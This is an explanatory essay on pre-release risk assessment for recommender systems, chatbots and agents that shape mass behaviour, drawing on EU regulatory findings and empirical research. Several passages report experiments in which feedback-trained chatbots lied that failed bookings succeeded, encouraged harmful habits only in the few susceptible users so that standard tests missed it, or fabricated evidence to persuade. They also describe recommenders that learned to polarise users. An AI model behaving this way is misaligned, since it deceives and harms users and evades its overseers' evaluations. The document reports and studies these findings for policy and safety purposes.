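# Risk assessment before release for AI systems that shape the behaviour of large populations

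## What assessment before release would mean for AI that influences behaviour

Some products, such as medicines, cannot legally be sold until someone has examined the harm they could do. Regulators, lawyers and trade officials now discuss whether a similar rule should cover AI systems that change what large numbers of people do, such as video feeds, chatbots, AI companions, and agents that shop or book for their users. These systems work towards a measurable goal, often longer use or more purchases, and millions of people behave differently as a result. Under such a rule, a firm would have to find out how its system would change people's behaviour and what harm that would do before releasing it, and would keep certain safety duties afterwards.

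The engineers of a short-video app might train its feed to lengthen viewing. The software predicts which clip will hold each user longest, plays it, records how long the user stayed, and uses that record to choose the next clip. A regulator who learned of this feed a month before launch might want to know how much longer people watch than they would with a chronological list, and what they give up to do so, such as television, homework or sleep. The regulator might also ask what the feed shows a fourteen-year-old who lingers on clips about dieting, and what the firm will change if the answers are bad.

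The European Commission has raised such questions with TikTok, but long after launch. In February it preliminarily found that the company had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations could harm users (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including the time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. In November it issued further findings, saying that the more a user interacts with one type of clip, the more of that type the main feed recommends, including clips about sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time as a metric and to give more weight to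 preferences that users state themselves (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok rejects both sets of findings, which remain preliminary.

### The basic terms

Viewing time is this feed's *objective*, the quantity that engineers build or train a system to increase. Other common objectives are clicks, purchases and user approval. A *recommender system* is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. *Engagement* means measured use, such as viewing time, clicks, replies and return visits. An *AI companion* is a chatbot that people use as a friend, partner or confidant. Any influence it has comes through the text it generates, since it has no list to order. An *agent* also carries out tasks for the user, such as comparing products and paying for one.

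*Behavioural influence* is a change that such a system causes in what people do, choose or believe. The *population-level effect* is the sum or the distribution of those changes, and the same sum can come from very different distributions. Suppose a feed with 50 million users adds an average of four minutes a day per user compared with a chronological list (the *baseline*), which is more than three million extra hours a day in total. Every user could be spending four harmless extra minutes, or 98% could be unaffected while the remaining million each spend an extra three hours and twenty minutes. An assessment that reported only the average would not distinguish between these cases.

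*Ex ante* rules require a firm to examine or change a system before the public uses it, while *ex post* liability makes the firm pay compensation or a penalty after harm has happened. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, places assessment within what lawyers call risk regulation. An expert agency usually runs this kind of regulation and focuses more on harm across a population than on redress for one person. Its instruments range from strict licensing to light-touch self-regulation. Kaminski also points out that regulating a technology's risks normally assumes that society has already decided to use it. An assessment of the video feed would therefore examine how to make it safer, and would be an unusual place to consider whether such feeds should exist.

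*Systemic risk* means different things in finance and in EU platform law. In finance it is the risk that one failure spreads, as when a bank collapses, its creditors cannot pay their own debts, and sound institutions fail too. In the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that makes very large platforms and search engines assess and reduce systemic risks, it is a large-scale harm to society from one of those services, even if nothing spreads or collapses. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), which covers the February findings, uses the term in the DSA sense. Very many people scroll compulsively, and each of them could do so without affecting the others.

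### Four separate duties

Talk of "assessment before release" often runs together four duties that a law can impose separately.

A duty to *assess* requires the firm to investigate likely harms and record what it finds. On its own, this duty still lets the firm decide whether to launch. The makers of the video feed could report that teenagers will probably sleep less, file the report and launch on schedule.

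Under a duty to *obtain approval*, a firm cannot release a system until an authority agrees. Somebody must first decide what evidence is sufficient, and the wait costs money even if the system proves harmless. People who associate "assessment" with medicines usually have this duty in mind.

The duty to *reduce risk* concerns the product itself. A firm can assess risks well and still fail to reduce them, and the Commission accuses TikTok of something close to that. TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems with its feed, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, but investigators found that the company had neither analysed them properly nor set appropriate safeguards. The February findings also separated assessment from *mitigation*, the changes meant to reduce the risk. The missing data on night-time use was a fault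 in the assessment, while the easily dismissed screen-time reminders and the parental controls that demand time and skill from parents were faults in the mitigation. A law could even require mitigation without an assessment, for example by forbidding autoplay for children.

The duty to *monitor* begins at release. A feed keeps learning from its users, engineers keep changing it, and it may harm kinds of people the trial did not include. One way to monitor is to withhold the new feature from a *holdout group* of randomly chosen users and compare them with everyone else for months. Without a duty to monitor, a firm could truthfully report small effects from a four-week trial and never measure them again.

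### The Swedish comparison with medicines, food additives and finance

In April 2026 the National Board of Trade Sweden (Kommerskollegium) published *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by its adviser Heidi Lund. It makes a fairly cautious case that AI should face the same kind of scrutiny as other risky products. The analysis describes a "blind spot" in EU law. Regulators can act against illegal content, technical faults and harm to identifiable people, but they have far fewer means to act when a lawful design slightly changes the behaviour of millions of people.

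Lund briefly compares AI systems with medicines, food additives and financial products, which face risk assessment before release and safety obligations afterwards. Lund argues that these duties have not prevented innovation and have steered it towards safer products. Lund therefore sees "no clear principled reason" to exempt AI systems whose objectives demonstrably shape behaviour at scale, where effects on the population are foreseeable.

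Lund argues from parity, leaving it to anyone who would exempt a video feed to name the relevant difference between it and a drug. Lund does not try to show that the two are equally dangerous. Later in the same document, Lund explains that the law has lagged because harm to behaviour and thinking is difficult to define, prove and attribute, and because rules against it raise concerns about freedom of expression. Lund treats these as obstacles, but a critic could fairly call them principled reasons to treat the feed differently, or at least the beginnings of some. Lund gives no source for the claim about innovation.

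There is also a gap between influence and harm. An app that gets people to practise Spanish every day has an objective that demonstrably shapes behaviour at scale, and hardly anyone would want to regulate it like a medicine. Lund needs an account of which influence is risky, and offers three types:

- *Informational risks* concern what circulates and who controls it. A marketplace's recommender might promote misleading reviews of some sellers and push their competitors down the page.
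- *Cognitive risks* are long-term effects on how people perceive and interpret information. Lund's example is a news feed that shows so few successes of European technology firms that investors come away with a lasting misperception.
- *Behavioural risks* concern choices and actions, and include designs that create dependence as well as rankings that steer shoppers towards a few dominant suppliers.

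The examples come from a trade agency, but the types also apply to the video feed, where one episode can involve all of them. Lund describes the "SkinnyTok" trend, in which a user pauses on a weight-loss clip, the software counts the pause as interest, and more extreme dieting clips follow while medical advice becomes rarer. The narrowing range of clips is an informational effect. If extreme thinness starts to look normal to the user, the effect is cognitive, and if the user stops eating properly, it is behavioural.

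Kommerskollegium then traces how effects on a single user become effects on society. Ranking, personalisation and the pursuit of engagement slightly shift one person's attention and choices. This happens every session, and the user's response becomes data that reinforces the next selection. Across millions of users and many years, small, lawful influences add up to a change in what a population sees, prefers and does. "A single recommendation is not harmful," Lund writes, but a million of them, optimised towards the same behavioural outcome, may be.

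Much of the argument depends on that last condition. Small effects add up only if they point the same way. There is good reason to expect this of viewing time, because the feed aims to increase it for every user. But a feed that maximises viewing may move one user's opinions to the left and another's to the right, leaving the average unchanged while the spread widens. An assessor would need separate evidence that the feed changes individuals, that the change lasts, and that the changes accumulate instead of cancelling out. EU chemicals law, which Lund mentions in a footnote, may be a better parallel here than medicines. Early rules dealt with single substances and isolated hazards, and legislators later turned to the combined effect of repeated exposure to many chemicals.

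Lund proposes no new legislation. In the interview that accompanies Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks*, Lund asks for better use of existing laws, with stronger enforcement and better access to data. The closing chapter goes a little further, suggesting that regulatory frameworks "could include" assessment of behavioural risks in advance, obligations to monitor and mitigate, and proportionate access to data for supervisors. Lund borrows advance assessment from the rules for medicines and food additives, but not the approval those products generally need before sale, so the proposal is milder than the comparison suggests.

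Lund also sets a demanding condition, that any new measure first undergo an impact assessment demonstrating that its effects can be "monitored, measured and verified". Yet Lund concedes that researchers still dispute the size of some of the effects, including filter bubbles (feeds that show people mostly what they already agree with) and the loss of shared standards for what counts as reliable knowledge, and that evidence of consequences for trade is limited. Lund thinks experiments have settled that algorithms can change behaviour, but not whether the effects are large and persistent enough to deserve a regulator's attention. An advocate of the parity argument has to show that they are before using the word "demonstrably".

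### Whether language models personalise their answers

A footnote in the Swedish analysis wrongly states that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, do not personalise outputs to individual users and give broadly similar responses to all. This error affects what an assessor would have to test. Lund concludes that the dangers also differ, with recommender systems splitting the public into groups that see different things and chatbots presenting contested knowledge as settled on a vast scale.

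ChatGPT has personalised answers since April 2024, when OpenAI introduced its memory. The company extended this memory to users' earlier conversations in April 2025. On 4 June 2026, it began to release a stronger version, which compiles a picture of each user in the background, as Bonifacic (2026) reported that day in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. OpenAI's *Dreaming* shows answers to the same request with and without memory. For a few free days in Singapore, the answer without memory suggests the Marina Bay waterfront, Chinatown and the food halls. The answer with memory plans around wildlife photography, strong air conditioning and a dislike of cramped seating, and advises against a packed tour of the sights. Depending on plan and region, the system can also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, and can tailor web searches,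 according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can switch memory off. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* (Grush, 2026) discusses accumulated memory as a feature of all three assistants.

The footnote is partly right. The trained model can be the same for everyone, with personalisation happening when the product gives it facts about the user. A regulator who examined the model without the product would find largely what Lund describes.

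A chatbot's memory of a user can affect the personal advice it gives. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, making about 90 queries each, and then compared the personal advice that five models gave with and without context from those chats. When given a memory profile distilled from the chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 45% more overly agreeable advice, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 33% more and GPT 4.1 Mini gave 16% more. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The sample is small and newer models have replaced these, but the conversations were real.

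*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study from Meta, tested 14 models using invented users and 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing. It counted agreement as a failure only where the model should have corrected or qualified what the user said. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised such failures by 6.97 percentage points across the models. A conversation with some other persona also raised them, while long neutral text lowered them slightly, so part of the effect does not depend on knowing the particular user. The study tested single replies, so it provides little evidence about months of companionship. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, similarly found more deferential wording when memory was on, though it used word clouds for that comparison.

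The concern about fragmentation that Lund reserves for recommender systems therefore applies to chatbots too, alongside the worry about false authority. This also changes how chatbots and companions need to be tested, because an assessor who used only new, empty accounts would miss the extra agreement that a memory profile can bring, and could not tell a product that behaves like Gemini 2.5 Pro in the student experiment from one that behaves like GPT 5.1.

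## How a system's objective changes what people do

Video feeds and chatbots with memory adjust to their users. Users also adjust to the system, and firms train the next version on the resulting behaviour. This feedback loop can change behaviour in ways that the system's engineers planned and in ways that none of them considered.

### The loop in two commercial systems

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company with 400 million daily users, trains its recommender. Engineers reward the recommender for watch time, corrected for clip length so that long clips do not win just by being long. The recommender selects clips, users watch or swipe on, and the engineers use those reactions to train it again. Performance improved further when the training data reflected the recommender's own selections. In live tests, the new version increased the time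 people spent in the company's two apps by 0.467% and 0.741%.

Chatbots need an extra step, because no formula connects the wording of a reply to whether the user comes back tomorrow. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta handled this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained *reward models*, separate models that estimate how engaging a reply is. The main one learned from annotators' rankings of pairs of replies, and others learned from users' behaviour, such as whether someone wrote again within ten minutes. The team then trained the chatbot to write replies that scored higher on these estimates, released it, collected new conversations and repeated the process. It built 15 versions this way, and seven of the eight released to the public raised engagement in week-long tests.

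Both firms set out to increase use and succeeded. But an engagement score shows only that users stayed longer, not whether they stayed because the clips were better or because they had lost the habit of stopping.

### Influence that nobody intended

A system can influence people even when its engineers only want good predictions. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers a recommender whose engineers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can become more accurate by modelling its users better, which is what the engineers want. It can also become more accurate if its recommendations change its users, or change who uses the service, so that clicks become easier to predict. The paper uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in the data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour.

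A system can have an incentive to change what people do, yet behave as if it had none until engineers alter the training procedure. A firm that switched to a stronger training method could therefore release a manipulative feed even though nobody had written manipulation into the objective. The previous version's good behaviour would be weak evidence that the new one would behave well.

### The mathematics of performative prediction

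In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues described this loop mathematically. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Predictions can also make themselves wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of an app that names the fastest road, which becomes congested because so many drivers take it.

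Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, D. Engineers look for the model settings, written θ, that make the average error on D as small as possible. In performative prediction, people behave differently under different models, so each model brings about its own distribution, D(θ). The natural measure of a model is then its *performative risk*, the expected loss on the data that it brings about:

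PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is one observation, such as a user's characteristics and what that user did. The loss, ℓ, grows as the prediction gets worse. Minimising this risk is difficult because θ appears twice: changing the model changes both its predictions and the behaviour being predicted. Firms usually do not know D(θ) for models they have not yet released.

In practice, firms retrain. They release a model, gather data, fit a new model to those data and release that:

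θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Retraining may settle on a model that performs best on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. They prove that retraining settles quickly if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl, with one lowest point) and if a small change to the model has only a small effect on behaviour. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle.

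A stable model need not have the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same equations can describe a hypothetical feed. Half its users are football fans (X = +1) and half are not (X = −1). The feed predicts that a user will watch a football clip with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ represents the interest users already had and ε is the strength of the feed's influence. The feed influences users by showing football more prominently to those with high predictions. In this example, μ and ε are both 0.2.

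Without any influence from the feed, 70% of fans would watch. The first model predicts 70%, but releasing it raises the true figure to 74%. The next model predicts 74%, which raises the figure to 74.8%, and so on towards the stable point, θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where prediction and behaviour agree at 75%.

Performative risk is lowest beyond the stable point, at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.33. There the feed predicts that 83.3% of fans will watch, but only 76.7% do. Its expected squared error is still smaller than at the stable point (0.1833 against 0.1875), because the exaggerated predictions make fans more likely to watch and everyone else less likely to, and both groups become easier to predict. A firm could reach this model just by looking for the smallest error after release.

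The framework is less suited to modelling habits. It assumes that releasing the same model twice produces the same behaviour both times, but someone who has used a feed for a year may react differently from a newcomer. To represent that, researchers usually use *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and reward over a sequence of steps.

Accurate predictions after release are also poor evidence that a system has not changed people's behaviour. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test can tell apart from what happens. A firm could truthfully report that its feed very accurately predicts what people watch, even if the feed has changed what they watch.

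### Learning about people and steering them

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) distinguishes between learning, where a firm fits its model to behaviour it has already observed, and steering, where it chooses a model partly for the behaviour the model will produce. The 83.3% prediction for football fans is an example of steering.

A/B testing, in which a firm gives two versions to random groups of users and compares the results, can count as a way to steer people. On this view, steering is very ordinary. A team that keeps whichever version people watch longer is choosing between two effects on people, even if nobody on the team sees it that way. The winning version may have better clips or fewer natural places to stop, and the team could not tell which from the viewing figures alone.

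How much a firm can gain by steering depends on how far it can move its users. Hardt and colleagues call this its *performative power*:

P = sup over f of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z(u; f))]

The sum runs over all N users. Here z(u) is what user u does now, and z(u; f) is what u would do if the firm took action f, such as changing its ranking. The function dist measures the difference between the two, which for viewing time could be the minutes gained or lost. "Sup" (supremum) means that the formula uses the action with the largest effect. Performative power is therefore the largest average change a firm could cause across its users with any one action open to it.

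Any one experiment gives a lower bound on the firm's power. If one change to the ranking adds an average of six minutes, the firm's power is at least six minutes. The measure counts the size of each user's change regardless of direction, so opposite changes do not cancel. If an action made half the users watch ten minutes more news and the other half ten minutes less, the average viewing time would stay the same, but the firm's power would be at least ten minutes. The measure does not show whether a change is harmful.

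Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can do little better than learn from existing data. In their theoretical market, a monopoly that personalises its decisions has the most power, while two firms with perfectly interchangeable services can end up with none. Real feeds are seldom interchangeable, since each has its own record of the user. Hardt and colleagues designed performative power as a measure for competition policy, where regulators struggle to define the market for a digital platform.

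### Recommenders that gain by shifting preferences

Researchers first used simulations to study whether a system would learn to steer people without being programmed to. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and a recommender that offered each of them 30 political articles. They added a rule, loosely based on research into polarisation, that being shown an article from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own.

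In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of its turns with left-wing users learning their political views. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. This reduced clicks at first, but it polarised the users, who then clicked more of the left-wing articles they were shown later. Of the five users, only the centrist was not treated in a similar way. Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately chose an algorithm that provably converges on the best strategy, so their result shows that manipulation was the best strategy in this small simulation, but not whether a commercial system would find it.

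*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used simulated users whose preferences drifted towards whatever the feed made convenient. Users with certain preferences chose more consistently, which made them easier to serve. A recommender that maximised long-run engagement moved users towards one such set of preferences and scored 7.49 for engagement. A short-sighted recommender, which considered only the next choice, moved them in the same direction less strongly and scored 5.71. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting that rewarded manipulation.

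They also proposed something close to an assessment before release. A firm would train a model of its users on past interactions, simulate how their preferences would shift under a new recommender, and compare this with the shift under random recommendations. It could then penalise the recommender for the difference. The penalty cut the long-run recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 but raised a combined score from 6.33 to 16.05. Besides engagement, this score counts how well the chosen items suit the preferences users began with and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

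These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When Carroll and colleagues instead used a model of user change learned from past data, their estimates still ranked the penalised recommender above the manipulative one, but put the manipulative one's combined score at 7.17, when the true value was 3.36. An assessor could have used the learned model to choose the safer design, but would have badly underestimated how much worse the other was.

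Later simulations use language models as simulated users. The framework in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) retrains the recommender after each round on these users' reactions. Tests on historical logs cannot reproduce this feedback because the logs contain only reactions to an older system's choices.

### Chatbots that learn from approval

Unlike a feed, which can show only clips that somebody has made, a chatbot can write whatever earns the reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by language models. Some of these simulated users talked about problems such as drug use. Others wanted to book a ticket but could not see that the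 booking tool had failed. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits when users rewarded encouragement, and to tell customers that failed bookings had gone through.

The experimenters then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-style conversations susceptible, meaning they rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement) showed no difference from the original model. This is a serious problem for any assessment that samples typical users, because they would not have seen the harmful behaviour.

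The remedies had mixed results. Adding conventional safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when these examples made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned instead to talk customers out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Williams and colleagues had written the susceptibility into their simulated users, so the 2% result shows that a chatbot can learn to find such people if they exist, but not how many there are.

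Competition for an audience produces similar pressure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on the choices of 20 simulated personas who compared rival sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Harmful content increased in nine out of ten cases. The share of one model's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, a relative increase of 188.6% from a low base. On the same task, the other model's posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

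The 6.3% increase in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing cited in the abstract come from two different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% raised deception by 5.7%, while the method that raised deception by 14.0% lifted the model's win rate over its untrained version by 5.9 percentage points. The simulated audience was a fair guide to what sells, since human participants preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

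Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey, where fabrication is easier to check because each trial has a fixed list of evidence. One language model played the prosecutor, and another played a juror who reported the probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The prosecutor was rewarded for raising that probability, with a small bonus for correct formatting. When the juror started at 10%, the smallest prosecutor model raised the probability to an average of 59% before training and 96% afterwards. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

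Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, so the reward did not require lying. But the reward was the same whether the prosecutor won a conviction by argument or by invention. As training went on, the prosecutor also became worse at recognising its own fabrications when asked about them. Some of its false claims were therefore errors it did not recognise, and a rule against only deliberate deception would not cover them. The best remedy combined guidance on acceptable tactics, a few clean demonstrations and a penalty for bad tactics.

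These experiments show that ordinary optimisation can produce manipulation when manipulation improves the system's score on its objective. Experiments on real users are needed to find out how often it does.

### Small shifts in a large population

An influence too small for any one person to notice can still change the number of people in an extreme group. A hypothetical feed has 50 million users whose bedtimes follow a normal distribution around 11 p.m., with a standard deviation of one hour. If the feed delays everyone's bedtime by three minutes, or 0.05 standard deviations, 1 a.m. goes from 2 standard deviations above the mean to 1.95. The share of users who go to bed after 1 a.m. rises from 2.28% to 2.56%, an increase of an eighth, or about 142,000 people. The group that goes to bed after 2 a.m. is much smaller but grows by nearly 18%, or about 12,000 people.

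This sort of figure is easy to misuse. None of the 142,000 people lost more than three minutes to the feed. Someone who used to go to bed at 12:58, for example, now goes at 1:01. If every lost minute is equally harmful, the 1 a.m. threshold is irrelevant and the total loss is 150 million minutes a night, with each person losing very little. The number of people who stay up past 1 a.m. matters only if harm rises steeply around that hour, which would need evidence.

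The calculation also assumes that the feed shifts everyone's bedtime equally, which is unlikely if the feed is personalised. Suppose the average bedtime stayed at 11 p.m. but the standard deviation grew from 60 to 63 minutes. The share of people going to bed after 1 a.m. would then rise to 2.84%, an increase of about 283,000 people, and the number going to bed before 9 p.m. would rise by the same amount.

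### What a firm can foresee

The Swedish case for advance assessment covers only foreseeable effects. Some of these can be predicted from the system's objective before anyone uses the product. If training works, a feed rewarded for viewing time will keep people watching longer than the version it replaces. If a firm trains a booking agent on the approval of customers who cannot see whether a booking succeeded, it should expect the agent to report success falsely.

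A firm can also work out whether its system has an incentive to steer users' preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a causal diagram to do this. Manipulation is "learnable" if recommendations can change a user's preferences and those preferences affect later clicks that add to the reward. Checking this requires knowledge of the system's design but hardly any data. A system *exploits* the opportunity only if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect preferences. Testing this requires an experiment or a simulation.

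Other effects depend on the users. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, preferences shifted in a direction that depended on which preferences made people easy to serve, and the engagement objective does not contain that information. No one could have deduced from the popularity objective in El and Zou's experiment that disinformation would rise in one model and fall in the other. A viewing-time objective does not show whether the extra minutes replace television or sleep, which users lose sleep, or whether they would recover it after leaving the app. A firm has to collect the relevant data to foresee these effects. If it never measures late-night use, it can truthfully say that it did not expect its users to sleep less.

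## How large the measured effects are

In most experiments with real users, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds or chatbots and compare the groups afterwards. The average effects are mostly small, and several studies found no change in mood or hostility between political parties.

Many studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. A shift of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of a group to a position above about 54% of it.

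### Facebook's experiments of 2010 and 2020

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, about 60 million adults saw a message at the top of their Facebook feed encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. About 611,000 others saw the message without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw no message. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) checked public voting records for roughly a tenth of these users. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' pictures than among those who saw no message. The message without pictures made no measurable difference. The paper estimates about 340,000 additional votes when the influence on friends is included.

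Few studies since Facebook's voting experiment have used official records to measure an act as consequential as voting. But the experiment tested one message on one day, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a ranking algorithm over a whole year.

Meta worked with academics on a closer test during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared users given a chronological feed with users who kept the usual algorithm, following about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram for three months. The chronological group spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, including more from untrustworthy sources. Neither their political attitudes nor their *affective polarisation* (hostility towards the other party) measurably changed.

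However, Facebook had introduced emergency settings around the election to limit misinformation, and these changed its usual algorithm for part of the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in a letter to *Science*, calculated that the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds fell by about a quarter while the settings were in force. They objected that readers might wrongly credit Facebook's normal algorithm with filtering out misinformation. The settings also weaken the finding on polarisation, because during that period the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm.

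### Three experiments on X

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied X, formerly Twitter, without the company's cooperation. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users rated both sets in random order. Tweets from the engagement feed expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). Users liked the engagement feed's tweets slightly better overall (0.06 SD) but liked its political tweets less (0.18 SD). Users were reacting to single tweets in one sitting, so the study is much better evidence of what the algorithm selects than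 of any lasting effect.

Milli and colleagues also ranked the same tweets by whether users said they wanted to see more like them, which is close to what the European Commission wants from TikTok. The resulting feed was less angry. It was also less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) rearranged the feeds of 1,256 American users during the 2024 election campaign. Their browser extension monitored each feed for three days, then spent seven days either moving hostile political posts down or adding more of them. Control groups kept their normal feeds. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people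 who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder. Each change is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility.

The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the warmer group of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Users reported changes in anger and sadness while scrolling, but these were no longer detectable in the survey afterwards. Neither version measurably changed how much people used X, so a platform might be able to show fewer hostile posts without people using it less, at least for a week.

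*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranking, rather than one that researchers imposed through an extension. The study paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (SD) and moved views on policy and current news in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. Of those who switched, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes.

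Gauthier and colleagues have a plausible explanation for this asymmetry. The algorithm promoted conservative activists, and some users began to follow them and kept seeing their posts after returning to a chronological feed. The 2020 experiments only switched the algorithm off, so they could have missed an effect that had already happened. But only 24% of participants had started on the chronological feed, which X users must actively choose, and these people may react differently from other users. The researchers could adjust for age and education but not for personality.

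### Political persuasion by chatbots

Conversations with chatbots have produced larger shifts in opinion than changes to feeds have. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added very little. The most persuasive combination moved people about 16 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with people whom no chatbot tried to persuade. In follow-ups a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the most persuasive chatbots gave the most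 information and also the most misinformation.

Opinions about candidates moved less in the United States than in Canada and Poland. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people were assigned to a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Among about 2,300 Americans, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, which is several times the usual effect of a video advertisement. Opposition voters moved by around ten points in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118). About a third of the effect lasted for more than a month. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effects in a real campaign could differ (Nature Asia, 2025).

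A campaign would also have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. If an advertisement moves viewers by one point and reaches 40% of voters, it shifts the electorate by an average of 0.4 points. A chatbot that moves people by four points but reaches only 5% of voters shifts it by 0.2. If rival campaigns both used chatbots, they could cancel out much of each other's influence.

An AI's ability to persuade can be useful. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a chatbot argue with 2,190 Americans against a conspiracy theory that each of them believed. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

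### Loneliness and dependence

Studies of chatbots and loneliness seem to contradict each other, partly because they compare the chatbot with different alternatives. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a companion every day for a week felt less lonely after each session, and on most days they were less lonely than a control group, although the control group also became less lonely over the week. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to spend 21 days either chatting with Replika, an AI companion, or playing word games. Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

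The most useful comparison may be one by Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), described in SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026). For two weeks, nearly 300 first-semester students texted a supportive chatbot, texted another student chosen at random, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only texting another student reduced loneliness more than the journal did. A companion chatbot may well cheer someone up for an evening without making them any less lonely by the end of the month. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites better results from structured mental health programmes, in which chatbots have reduced anxiety and improved well-being.

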